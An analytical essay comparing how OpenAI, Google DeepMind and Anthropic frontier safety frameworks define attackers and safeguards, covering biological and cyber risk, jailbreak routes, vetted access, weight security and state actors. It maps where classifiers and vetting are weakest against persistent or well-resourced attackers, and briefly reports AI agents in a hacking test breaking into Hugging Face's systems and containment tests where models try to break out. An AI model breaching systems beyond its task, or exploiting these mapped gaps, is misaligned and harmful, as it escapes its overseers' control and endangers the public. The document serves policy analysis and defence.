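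Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's capability evaluations should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract from a model, using the strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI doesn't publish a profile of that adversary, and its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models internally. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on models beyond High, but reserves the right to redact or summarise it.

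### Silence and stated exclusion

In the framework, OpenAI neither excludes state actors nor promises to stop them. It comes closest to excluding them in the column that describes the risks, where the risk for biology and chemistry at the High level is more frequent terrorism "by non-state actors" using known threats. On a strict reading, OpenAI has to minimise only that risk, which does not include misuse by a state laboratory with ordinary accounts.

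The appendix on malicious users suggests the opposite. Its robustness claim, that "users cannot use the model to cause the harm", makes no exception for users who work for a government. OpenAI's security controls are similarly general. They protect against "external and internal adversaries", but the framework gives no RAND level or other indication of how strong those adversaries might be.

OpenAI's silence is harder for outsiders to challenge than a stated exclusion, because OpenAI has given no reason that evidence could contradict. By contrast, Anthropic excluded some state programmes in 2025 because it expected its model to add little to what they could do, so anyone with evidence to the contrary could challenge the exclusion.

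A stated exclusion also settles in advance what counts as a failure. Suppose investigators found that a state's hackers had spent months extracting help from a High model through paid accounts. The episode would be harmful but consistent with OpenAI's policy if the company had excluded states, and a failure if it had promised to stop them. Under the existing text, OpenAI could give either account afterwards without clearly contradicting the framework.

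OpenAI has not stated its position on state attackers, but that is not evidence that it ignores them. Its unpublished threat models may cover states in detail, and safeguards built for "users" in general will stop some state users too. Taken literally, the framework promises protection against every malicious user, which in one respect is more demanding than Anthropic's list.

### The cyber levels in 2026

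On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. This was a precautionary designation, like the one it had made for biology in July 2025. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, writing on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The system card describes safeguards "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors". This is a modest aim, because safeguards can impede attackers without stopping them, and the term "threat actors" does not exclude any kind of attacker.

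Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the next level, Critical, for a forthcoming model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Experts had tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a single HTML file.

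The 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for Critical models. It committed OpenAI to halting further development until the company had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra seems to have reached it before the update, and OpenAI set out the requirements in the September post rather than in the framework. Safeguards must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish.

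This is a much stronger promise than "impede and disrupt". It has no qualifier such as "non-state" or "most", so read literally it covers intelligence services as well as teenagers. As evidence, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say in the post how much time or skill went into the jailbreaks, so readers can't tell which attackers the figure applies to.

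A refusal rate alone is also a poor measure of protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is not an estimate of how often attackers get through, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring behind the model's refusals.

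OpenAI does divide Astra's users in one way, by how risky it considers their accounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, explains that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This works against attackers who behave suspiciously, but less well against those with the resources to look ordinary by spreading their work over many accounts or keeping the revealing steps off the platform. The 2025 framework lists identity checks and measures to stop banned users returning as possible safeguards, and such an attacker would test both.

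The September post also treats the model itself as a possible attacker. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards that can quickly detect and contain harmful actions by Astra, during development as well as after release.

### Vetted defenders and the attackers who remain

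The skills that let a model attack a system also let it find the holes that defenders need to fix. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. To address this, OpenAI loosens the limits for customers it has vetted.

OpenAI began with a pilot in February, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By May, according to Business Today (2026), its Daybreak programme had three versions of its model: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards for general use, GPT-5.5 with trusted access for defensive security work, and a specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. Astra's advanced cyber functions went first to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

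In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to selected customers in another tier, Daybreak Red. This tier is for authorised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

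These customers may do much of what OpenAI's safeguards must prevent "malicious actors" from doing with Astra. To protect against such actors here, OpenAI relies on the third of its claims, trust-based access, and it faces different attackers as a result. With ordinary accounts, it has to worry about people who can defeat a classifier. With vetted accounts, it has to worry about attackers who don't need a jailbreak, namely a front company that passes the checks, a dishonest employee at a genuine security firm, and a thief who takes over an approved account.

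The tiers therefore divide users by trust, whereas Anthropic's lists divided attackers mainly by method and backing. A government agency that defends its country's networks could be a trusted customer, but a hostile intelligence service is among the organisations best able to set up a convincing front company or recruit somebody inside an approved one. To show that vetted access keeps such a service out, OpenAI would need evidence about its vetting, for example from testers who apply under false identities, rather than results from jailbreak testing.

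CNA also reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that want to distil its models. None of the framework's thresholds mention distillers. If they succeed, they have their own model with some of the original's abilities but without its account checks.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but the new document includes an actor that the older one lacks.

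It sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, for CBRN weapons and for loss of control over AI systems. The second cyber tier repeats most of the High threshold but adds that the model gives substantial uplift "to small organizations". This is the closest OpenAI comes to naming the attacker behind its cyber thresholds, and it suggests that OpenAI is worried about small groups gaining abilities that used to need a larger staff. Neither this tier nor the third mentions states, and the third, which repeats the Critical threshold, names no attacker at all.

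For biology and chemistry, the upper two tiers use the same novice and expert as the Preparedness Framework. The lowest tier includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". A model can therefore make weapons work easier for trained specialists and stay in the bottom tier, provided it does not help novices enough to reach a higher tier or lead experts to something new. This confirms the gap in the older thresholds, which an established state programme would fall into.

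The Governance Framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Many more attackers could cause harm on that scale than could kill thousands, which may be why small organisations appear here.

It also brings back manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI names no actor, though governments are obvious suspects in such campaigns, and it calls its approach exploratory.

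### The rewrite

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026 that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the framework accordingly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December, so what it will say about attackers is unknown.

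OpenAI's attention seems to have shifted to AI systems that exceed their authority. They are the main opponent in two of its other posts, which give human attackers much less attention. The August post is about monitoring models, aligning them and limiting what they can reach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage from training to release and particularly emphasizes keeping models under development away from the live internet. OpenAI now tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

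An essay OpenAI published on 30 November goes further in this direction. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposes that the whole industry adopt capability thresholds and that developers have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI considers "perplexity", its closest approximation of a model's IQ, the most promising basis for these thresholds, alongside other evaluations. The essay is a proposal, not the new framework. If the framework adopted such thresholds, they would no longer mention the novice or the expert, because a general score measures the model without reference to anyone it might help. OpenAI would then have to name its attackers in the safeguard requirements, where the 2025 framework is least specific about them.

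## Reading Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and comparing the three

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, describes would-be weapon makers by their resources, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe them by their skill. As a result, one framework can cover a person whom another does not. Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and has updated it three times, most recently as version 3.1 in April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found in late September that this was still the newest version, and Google does not appear to have replaced it since.

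Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum abilities a model would need for each.

### The attacker in each version

| Version | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Biology only: a non-expert making known threats; an expert, "PhD or above", making novel ones | An amateur at one level, nobody at the other | No level |
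| 2.0, February 2025 | "Low-resourced actor" | Nobody at either level, but the explanation mentions "fairly well-resourced threat actors" | No level |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Nobody, but the explanation mentions "well-resourced state actors" | Nobody |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, at two tiers of harm | The same | Nobody |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) made the biggest change to the weapons thresholds, replacing the two biology levels with a single one that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this level if it significantly helped a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increased that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google dropped the level for experts making new pathogens and has not restored it.

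Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended the actors it considers from those with low resources to those with "low to medium" resources. Google doesn't define either term by money, staff or equipment. To reach the threshold, a model must now give these actors uplift in "reference scenarios", which the framework does not list, and the uplift must result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so the availability of a rival's chatbot does not reduce it.

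The new harm test may have made the level harder to reach, even though adding medium-resourced actors should have made it easier. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning for this level under the old rules, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not under the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro was not obviously weaker in biology. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it did significantly better on one set of laboratory benchmarks and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Google attributes the different result to a framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

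Google stopped naming an attacker in its cybersecurity levels. Version 1.0 had a level for models that let an amateur carry out sophisticated attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. In version 2.0, Google replaced this with a level for models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, explaining that the people who would benefit were already fairly well resourced. Version 3.0 dropped the level for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. The one remaining cyber level applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale.

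This level depends only on harm, so it does not matter who gets the help. Taken literally, it would cover a model that let a state's hackers do severe additional damage, even if amateurs couldn't use the model. The weapons level is narrower because it excludes help that only a well-funded programme can use, however much harm follows.

The manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. It applies equally whether a fraud ring or a government uses the model.

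### How Google tests against these attackers

Google's analysis of Gemini 3 Pro fits the literal reading of the cyber level. Google studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including state espionage, ransomware and worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, asked one or two specialists what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of the work AI might automate. State operations therefore influenced how Google judges cyber uplift, even though the threshold does not mention them.

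For weapons, specialists split each scenario into stages and summarized what an attacker could learn from the internet alone. They then tested whether the model could offer particular kinds of attacker more than that. Google found minimal uplift for actors with low to medium resources, mostly time saved. Outside testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users but gave less trained users little help and sometimes made them do worse.

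Google's threshold covers both trained and untrained users with limited resources, so the difference between them matters. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using AI models, including an older Gemini, with novices using only the internet. A skilled microbiologist may also have few resources, and a null result among novices would be weak evidence about whether the models help someone with that training.

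Google's October 2026 judgement on a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, is less reassuring. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying it "cannot rule out" that the model without safeguards is approaching the cyber level and, for biological information, the weapons level. Google reports that it has added safeguards in response. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on threat models and on how Google grades the severity of jailbreaks, but thezvi complains that many of the report's scores are impossible to interpret.

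Both thresholds are "level 1", and Google has no level 2 for either. In version 1.0, Google expected to add higher levels when models came close to the existing ones. A second level for weapons could cover the well-funded teams that the first leaves out.

### Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adds a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, meant to catch less extreme risks earlier. It sets two, one for CBRN weapons and one for models that might evade human oversight, and none for cyberattacks or manipulation.

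The tracked level for weapons names the same low to medium resourced actors as the critical level and changes only the harm, which must be "significant but not severe". If a model helped a small group make enough of a toxic chemical to kill several people in one building, that might count as significant harm. Helping the same group with a pathogen that could start an epidemic would fall under the critical level. Google decides where significant harm becomes severe, and gives no number of deaths or amount of damage for either term. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

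A model at the tracked level needs safeguards before external release, and an assessment of the risk that remains with them in place. It does not need a safety case, and Google recommends no particular security level for it. Google can instead judge that the model's existing security is adequate.

The new tier therefore extends protection to smaller attacks by the people Google already had in mind. A model would not fall into either tier just because it greatly helped a state programme or a wealthy private group.

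### The safety case and the attacker it must answer

A safety case is an assessable argument that the developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. Google requires one before the external release of any model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. Staff develop safeguards, test how robust they are and estimate the remaining risk. A governance body, which Google doesn't name, then decides whether that risk is acceptable. Google can reopen the safety case if new evidence emerges after release.

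The framework does not specify which attacker a safety case has to address. For weapons, the threshold describes risk from low to medium resourced actors, so a safety case could pass by showing that safeguards would stop them, without considering a better-funded team. For cyberattacks and manipulation, the threshold sets no such limit, so Google has to decide how capable an attacker to consider.

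Google improved its example of a successful test in version 3.1. The example in version 3.0 was a test showing that safeguards made the risk substantially lower than that of the same model without them, which weak safeguards could achieve if the original risk was high enough. The new example is that "threat actors are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards". This is more informative, but it still doesn't specify the attackers' skill, budget or time.

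Version 1.0 sketched a more measurable test. At one of its deployment safeguard levels, Google would set a robustness target based on a safety case, and a red team would have to show before release that the safeguards met it. The aim was to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance. Google had not yet assigned that level to any threshold, and version 2.0 replaced the levels with a general process.

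Other factors in the current process can weaken the link between the safety case and a particular attacker:

- **Scope of release.** A small private release may pose much less risk than a public one, so weaker safeguards may be enough.
- **Other developers' models.** If a rival's public model has reached the same level and has less effective safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.
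- **Past misuse.** If few people have tried to misuse models at this level, the safeguards don't need to be as strong.

Past misuse is a reasonable guide to common attackers such as fraudsters, but a poor one to a state programme, which may make very few attempts and hide them well. Google leaves marginal risk out of the threshold, then reintroduces it through the comparison with rivals. A model can therefore count as dangerous compared with a world without generative AI, but be acceptable to release because a worse-protected model is already available.

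Google also says that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to deal with employees who misuse a model for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Its misuse rules require deployment safeguards only for external releases, so a safety case does not have to cover such employees.

### Security levels and states

Version 3.0 recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 for all three kinds of misuse, and version 3.1 raised this to "Security Level 2+". The plus stands for extra measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google's examples include dedicated teams to detect insider threats, checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. RAND puts insiders and cybercrime syndicates in its OC3 class, which SL3 is meant to stop, so Google's new level falls between SL2 and SL3.

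Google also suggests tests that simulate advanced persistent threats, a term security specialists mostly use for state-backed hacking groups. It may therefore practise defending against such groups, but it does not claim to keep them out.

Google calls the change a recommendation for the whole field, and argues that such recommendations have limited value unless everyone follows them. Google can accept a lower level if its security matches that of comparable models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* therefore overstates the change by describing it as a commitment to a higher standard.

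The misuse thresholds and their explanations mention states only once. Google writes that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". But it thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated cyber defence and society's adaptation could limit the damage if the model's weights were stolen. This is the closest Google comes to excluding states, and it applies only to weight theft.

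For CBRN weapons, Google does not mention states. It argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as an OC3 group. But they need not steal it themselves. A criminal syndicate could steal the weights and publish them, and Google warns just before this argument that a leak could be highly damaging. The argument also no longer fits the recommendation, because Google wrote it to explain SL2 and kept it almost unchanged after adding measures against OC3 groups.

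Google recommends protection against stronger attackers when a model can do AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build much more dangerous ones. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, so the second recommendation covers many state operations even though Google doesn't mention states there. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google notes that most of its scenarios for risk from AI research capabilities involve well-resourced actors.

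### The three frameworks side by side

METR's comparison of developers' policies used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, both out of date. The table below uses the versions in force at the start of December 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, second version | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor in the threshold | Known weapons: people with basic technical backgrounds. Novel weapons: a well-resourced team without scarce specialists. Cyber: no threshold | Biology and chemistry: novices at High, experts at Critical. Cyber: nobody | CBRN: low to medium resourced actors. Cyber and manipulation: nobody |
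| Actor the deployment safeguards must withstand | Known weapons: individuals and relatively small teams. Novel weapons: well-resourced attackers in the industry recommendation, but Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Automated research: any user, including state-backed ones, in the industry recommendation | "Users" in general, though the risk described at High in biology comes from non-state actors | Unspecified "threat actors"; for CBRN, by implication, those in the threshold |
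| Actors excluded in words | None since version 3.0 removed the lists | None | None as users. On theft, Google declines stronger security against states interested in cyber-capable models |
| Actors not mentioned | States in the weapons rows; people who want help with hacking | States | States as users; well-resourced makers of CBRN weapons |
| Reason given | None in the current text. In 2025, for theft only: the model would add little to what these actors can already do | None | For theft only: for cyber, defences may adapt and security is costly; for CBRN, those who gain most are not strong thieves |

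Whether a threshold is defined by skill or by resources matters most for people who have one without the other. Suppose a trained virologist with very little money wants to make a known pathogen. If a model helped her enough, this would count towards Google's threshold, but not towards Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds for known weapons, which concern people with basic training. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards would still apply to her if the model had crossed a threshold by helping novices.

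Suppose a rich sect has no scientists. Its members would be novices under OpenAI's wording, and probably under Anthropic's. But if "medium" in Google's wording sets any upper limit on resources, the sect might be too rich to be covered. Google may not intend to exclude such a group, since it used evidence from novices to assess Gemini 3 Pro, but its wording allows that reading.

Anthropic and Google use "well-resourced" to describe different people. In Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, it describes a weapons team with millions of dollars and scientists with recent PhDs. Google's "well-resourced non-state external actors" are outsiders who might steal a model, and Google doesn't specify their budget. Google has no threshold for well-funded weapon makers, though a reader who saw the phrase in both documents might conclude that both companies were worried about them.

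This affects which questions the companies must ask about a new model. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to judge whether it could replace the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team lacks, and concluded that it could not. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed this threshold, but finds that the judgement relied too heavily on a few experts. Google's framework does not require such a judgement about Gemini.

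The three frameworks are least consistent in how they treat states. Anthropic names state-backed users only for automated research, Google names states only when discussing theft, and OpenAI doesn't name them at all. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* says that its threat scenarios take both state and non-state actors into account, but none of the three companies says this about its framework as a whole. A state laboratory that used ordinary accounts to work on a known pathogen might still count among OpenAI's "users" or Google's "threat actors", but it is harder to fit into Anthropic's "relatively small teams".

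## Checking which attackers the 2025 biological-risk safeguards were built for

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released at least one model that might have helped somebody make a biological weapon. To choose safeguards for a real model, a company has to decide what the attacker can already do and how much help they still need. Anthropic and OpenAI published much of their reasoning about this, which is more specific than anything in their frameworks.

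### What the companies knew about the models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3. After Sonnet 3.7, the company had already decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even if the need was unclear, partly to get practice. It kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2.

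OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI writes in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it.

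GPT-5 followed on 7 August, and OpenAI had less reason to worry about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the reasoning version as still "on the cusp" of High. OpenAI treated it as High mainly to prepare for later, stronger updates. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested a version without safeguards, found it about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High.

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August. It had earlier judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same series, reached none of its Critical Capability Levels. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Deep Think may have reached the "early warning alert threshold" for the first CBRN level. The article also describes this as crossing "a critical threshold", which overstates the finding, because under the version of the framework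 then in force, Google DeepMind set alerts to go off when a model might be approaching a critical level.

The safeguards on ChatGPT agent and Opus 4 were therefore precautionary, and they do not prove that chatbots can guide amateurs to a weapon. The companies were more definite about the higher thresholds. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level it expected to require for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. OpenAI had outside specialists test whether ChatGPT agent without safeguards could help design new biological threats, and they found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. Neither company's thresholds cover a trained scientist working alone who wants help with a known weapon.

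### From attacker to universal jailbreak in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the most explicit of these documents about how a picture of an attacker leads to a choice of safeguards. Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal, but the outline of its argument is public:

1. The attacker has only a basic technical background.
2. Such a person needs dozens of answers over weeks or months to make and use a weapon.
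3. To get that many answers past the safeguards, the attacker needs a highly effective universal jailbreak.
4. The safeguards should therefore make such jailbreaks rare and short-lived.

The argument depends on how Anthropic read the policy, which required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it should find the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly, but rejects that reading partly because the burden would be disproportionate. It also replaced the policy's moving baseline with a fixed one, the tools attackers had in 2023. OpenAI similarly uses a 2021 baseline.

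Anthropic's report starts from the CBRN-3 threshold and works out what a non-expert would need. Its main analysis therefore leaves out more capable people, such as trained microbiologists and state laboratories, though the report does not argue that they would gain little from Opus 4. Protection against novices also varied by weapon type, because at launch Anthropic's new classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A novice interested in a chemical weapon would mostly have met the refusals that Anthropic had already trained into the model.

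Anthropic based its claim about sustained help on consultations with biosecurity experts, who described making these weapons as demanding in knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often dependent on a few bottleneck steps. From this, Anthropic inferred that a non-expert would need repeated advice. However, it concedes that someone might get a good plan in a short session and then spend months carrying it out without the model. It has no confident view of how likely this is, and it "provisionally excluded" such cases from its primary analysis because a person with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continued advice.

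This argument is reasonable for novices, who could not diagnose what went wrong when their plan failed. But it shows only that long help is better than short help, and short help might still be enough. The assumption is much weaker for a trained scientist, who can already do most of the work and may need the model only for an afternoon to get past a single step.

Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak "highly effective" if the answers it produces stay detailed and correct. A jailbreak may meet this standard only in part, working on most questions in a field but making some of the answers vague or wrong. When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards, it wrote that the measures were not meant to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts.

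In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on earlier classifiers, the safeguards were far stronger against a person who needed eight answers than against a person who needed one. Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Some of the other 335 may have stopped trying, and Anthropic warns that the results may not carry over to the classifiers it deployed.

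Anthropic's remaining measures deal with jailbreaks that people find. It pays outsiders to report them, has contractors watch public forums and black markets, searches past traffic with slower and more powerful classifiers, and retrains the main classifiers on what it learns. It expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days.

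This is an expectation, not a measurement, but it is useful for comparing attackers. A novice who needs the model throughout a two-month project could use it properly on six to twelve of those days. A scientist with one question only has to wait for the next gap, which would come within a week or two if the gaps were spread evenly. Anthropic adds that jailbreaks usually make the answers worse, and it found that novices using one such jailbreak did no better than novices with only the internet. An expert would be better at noticing an incomplete answer and filling in the rest.

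### Where Anthropic admits lower protection

Anthropic says its safeguards protect less against threats that need relatively little help from a model and against ways of making CBRN weapons other than those it focused on. It considers both less likely, though it is unsure of this, and it did not read the standard as requiring strong assurance against them.

Anthropic designed its classifiers to block short dangerous exchanges as well as long ones. In automated tests, they blocked either the prompt or the model's answer in every case from an internal attack-planning exercise. They blocked 72.3% of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting. Anthropic did not expect to block all of these, because the benchmark leaves out clearly hazardous material. But a trained person would be most likely to ask for help with practical troubleshooting.

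Anthropic also considers seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. It judges publicly known jailbreaks the most important and the others unlikely. Its reasons apply differently to an attacker with a state's staff and money, as the last column shows.

| Route | Anthropic's reason for expecting little risk | The same route for a state programme |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly known universal jailbreak | Hard to find and quick to fix | Less important, since the programme has other routes |
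| Jailbreak the attacker finds and keeps secret | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and everyone else | A large team could search full time and would have no reason to publish |
| Jailbreak the attacker buys | The seller would have to deal only with buyers who stay quiet | The programme could outbid Anthropic, which paid at most $26,000 |
| Abuse of an exemption for trusted customers | Vetting and monitoring | A government laboratory might pass the vetting, or a hacker might take over an approved account |
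| Theft of the weights | Very hard for "the vast majority of attackers" | The ASL-3 Security Standard excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic |
| Use of a copy that somebody else stole and released | Theft is hard, and Anthropic would notice the copy and act to shut it down | Anthropic might have no way to shut down a copy under a government's protection |
| Harmless-looking questions | Classifiers are meant to catch them | Specialists know which harmless-looking questions matter |

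Anthropic relies on the ASL-3 Security Standard to argue that attackers will not steal a version of the model without safeguards. That standard excludes certain state programmes from the attackers it covers, which also limits the argument for the released model, though a reader of the Deployment Standard alone would not know this.

Anthropic promised to review its argument at least once a year and to watch for changes in its assumptions, including how long an attacker needs access to the model. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken the argument, it would investigate and correct the problem within 30 days. Evidence that an attacker needs only a short session would count as such a change.

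### OpenAI's novices and experts

OpenAI's account of its attackers covers more people than its framework does. OpenAI lists two pathways to harm that it addressed before releasing ChatGPT agent:

- **Pathway 1:** the model helps novices to acquire or create known biological threats and use them. This is the pathway that the High threshold describes.
- **Pathway 2:** the model directly helps experts to create, modify and use known biological threats. Specialists whom OpenAI consulted identified this one.

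Pathway 2 covers the trained scientists whom the High and Critical thresholds leave out, and OpenAI kept it for GPT-5. But it is not part of the framework, so OpenAI could drop it from a later system card without revising the framework or announcing a policy change.

OpenAI and its advisers worked through the stages of making and using one kind of known virus and asked where an attacker would turn to an AI model. They called a step critical if failing at it would make an attacker give up or lose a great deal of time, if AI would be central to completing it, and if it would be common to several types of attacker, such as "nation states, terrorist organizations, and/or lone-wolf scenarios". OpenAI's analysis therefore includes states, though its thresholds do not. But under the last condition, a step that only a state would attempt could not count as critical, however much AI helped with it.

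OpenAI concluded from these stages that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. This conclusion is close to Anthropic's and led OpenAI to the same priority, preventing universal jailbreaks. But OpenAI applies the conclusion to both pathways without explaining why an expert would need the model for as long as a novice.

OpenAI depends less on this assumption than Anthropic does because it blocks more. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve either medicine or a weapon. A classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model checks whether each answer is safe to show. An expert who asks one dangerous question should therefore face the same barrier as a novice who asks fifty. Anthropic designed its classifiers to block what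 it calls a narrow class of harmful information. OpenAI's wider rule also blocks more legitimate research, so the company planned to let vetted biologists get detailed dual-use answers, which would give a skilled attacker with a real scientific post a reason to apply.

OpenAI tested its safeguards with skilled people as well as novices. For ChatGPT agent, sixteen testers with relevant PhDs tried to get dangerous answers and sent OpenAI 179 reports, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed the problems or decided that its rules allowed the content. For GPT-5, nineteen biologists looked for jailbreaks through the API at OpenAI's request and reported 46 possible ones. Three contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development, and it says its monitor would have blocked all three.

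These tests are relevant to Pathway 2 because the testers had the training of the experts it describes, but the tests do not show how much such people would gain over what they could already do. Government testers posed a harder challenge. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had information about the safeguards that ordinary users lack, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. It later found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's protection. When OpenAI published the GPT-5 card, it had patched the seven attacks and was patching the jailbreak. OpenAI argues that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban.

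OpenAI's argument is weaker on one remaining risk, that users might combine individually harmless answers from several sessions into something dangerous. OpenAI considers this risk low because novices with no training in biology gained no significant help from ChatGPT agent in its own study. But experts are better placed to know which harmless pieces to ask for. The study therefore supports the claim for Pathway 1 but provides almost no evidence about Pathway 2. OpenAI gives the same reason in the GPT-5 card.

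GPT-5 was also the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology that outside developers could build into their own products. OpenAI notes that it can be hard to tell whether a developer or one of the developer's customers is seeking dangerous information. It may recommend that a developer label each customer's requests, and revoke access if the developer refuses. This helps against a malicious customer of an honest company. But an organised group could set up its own company and invent the customers, and OpenAI would then depend on its checks on developers.

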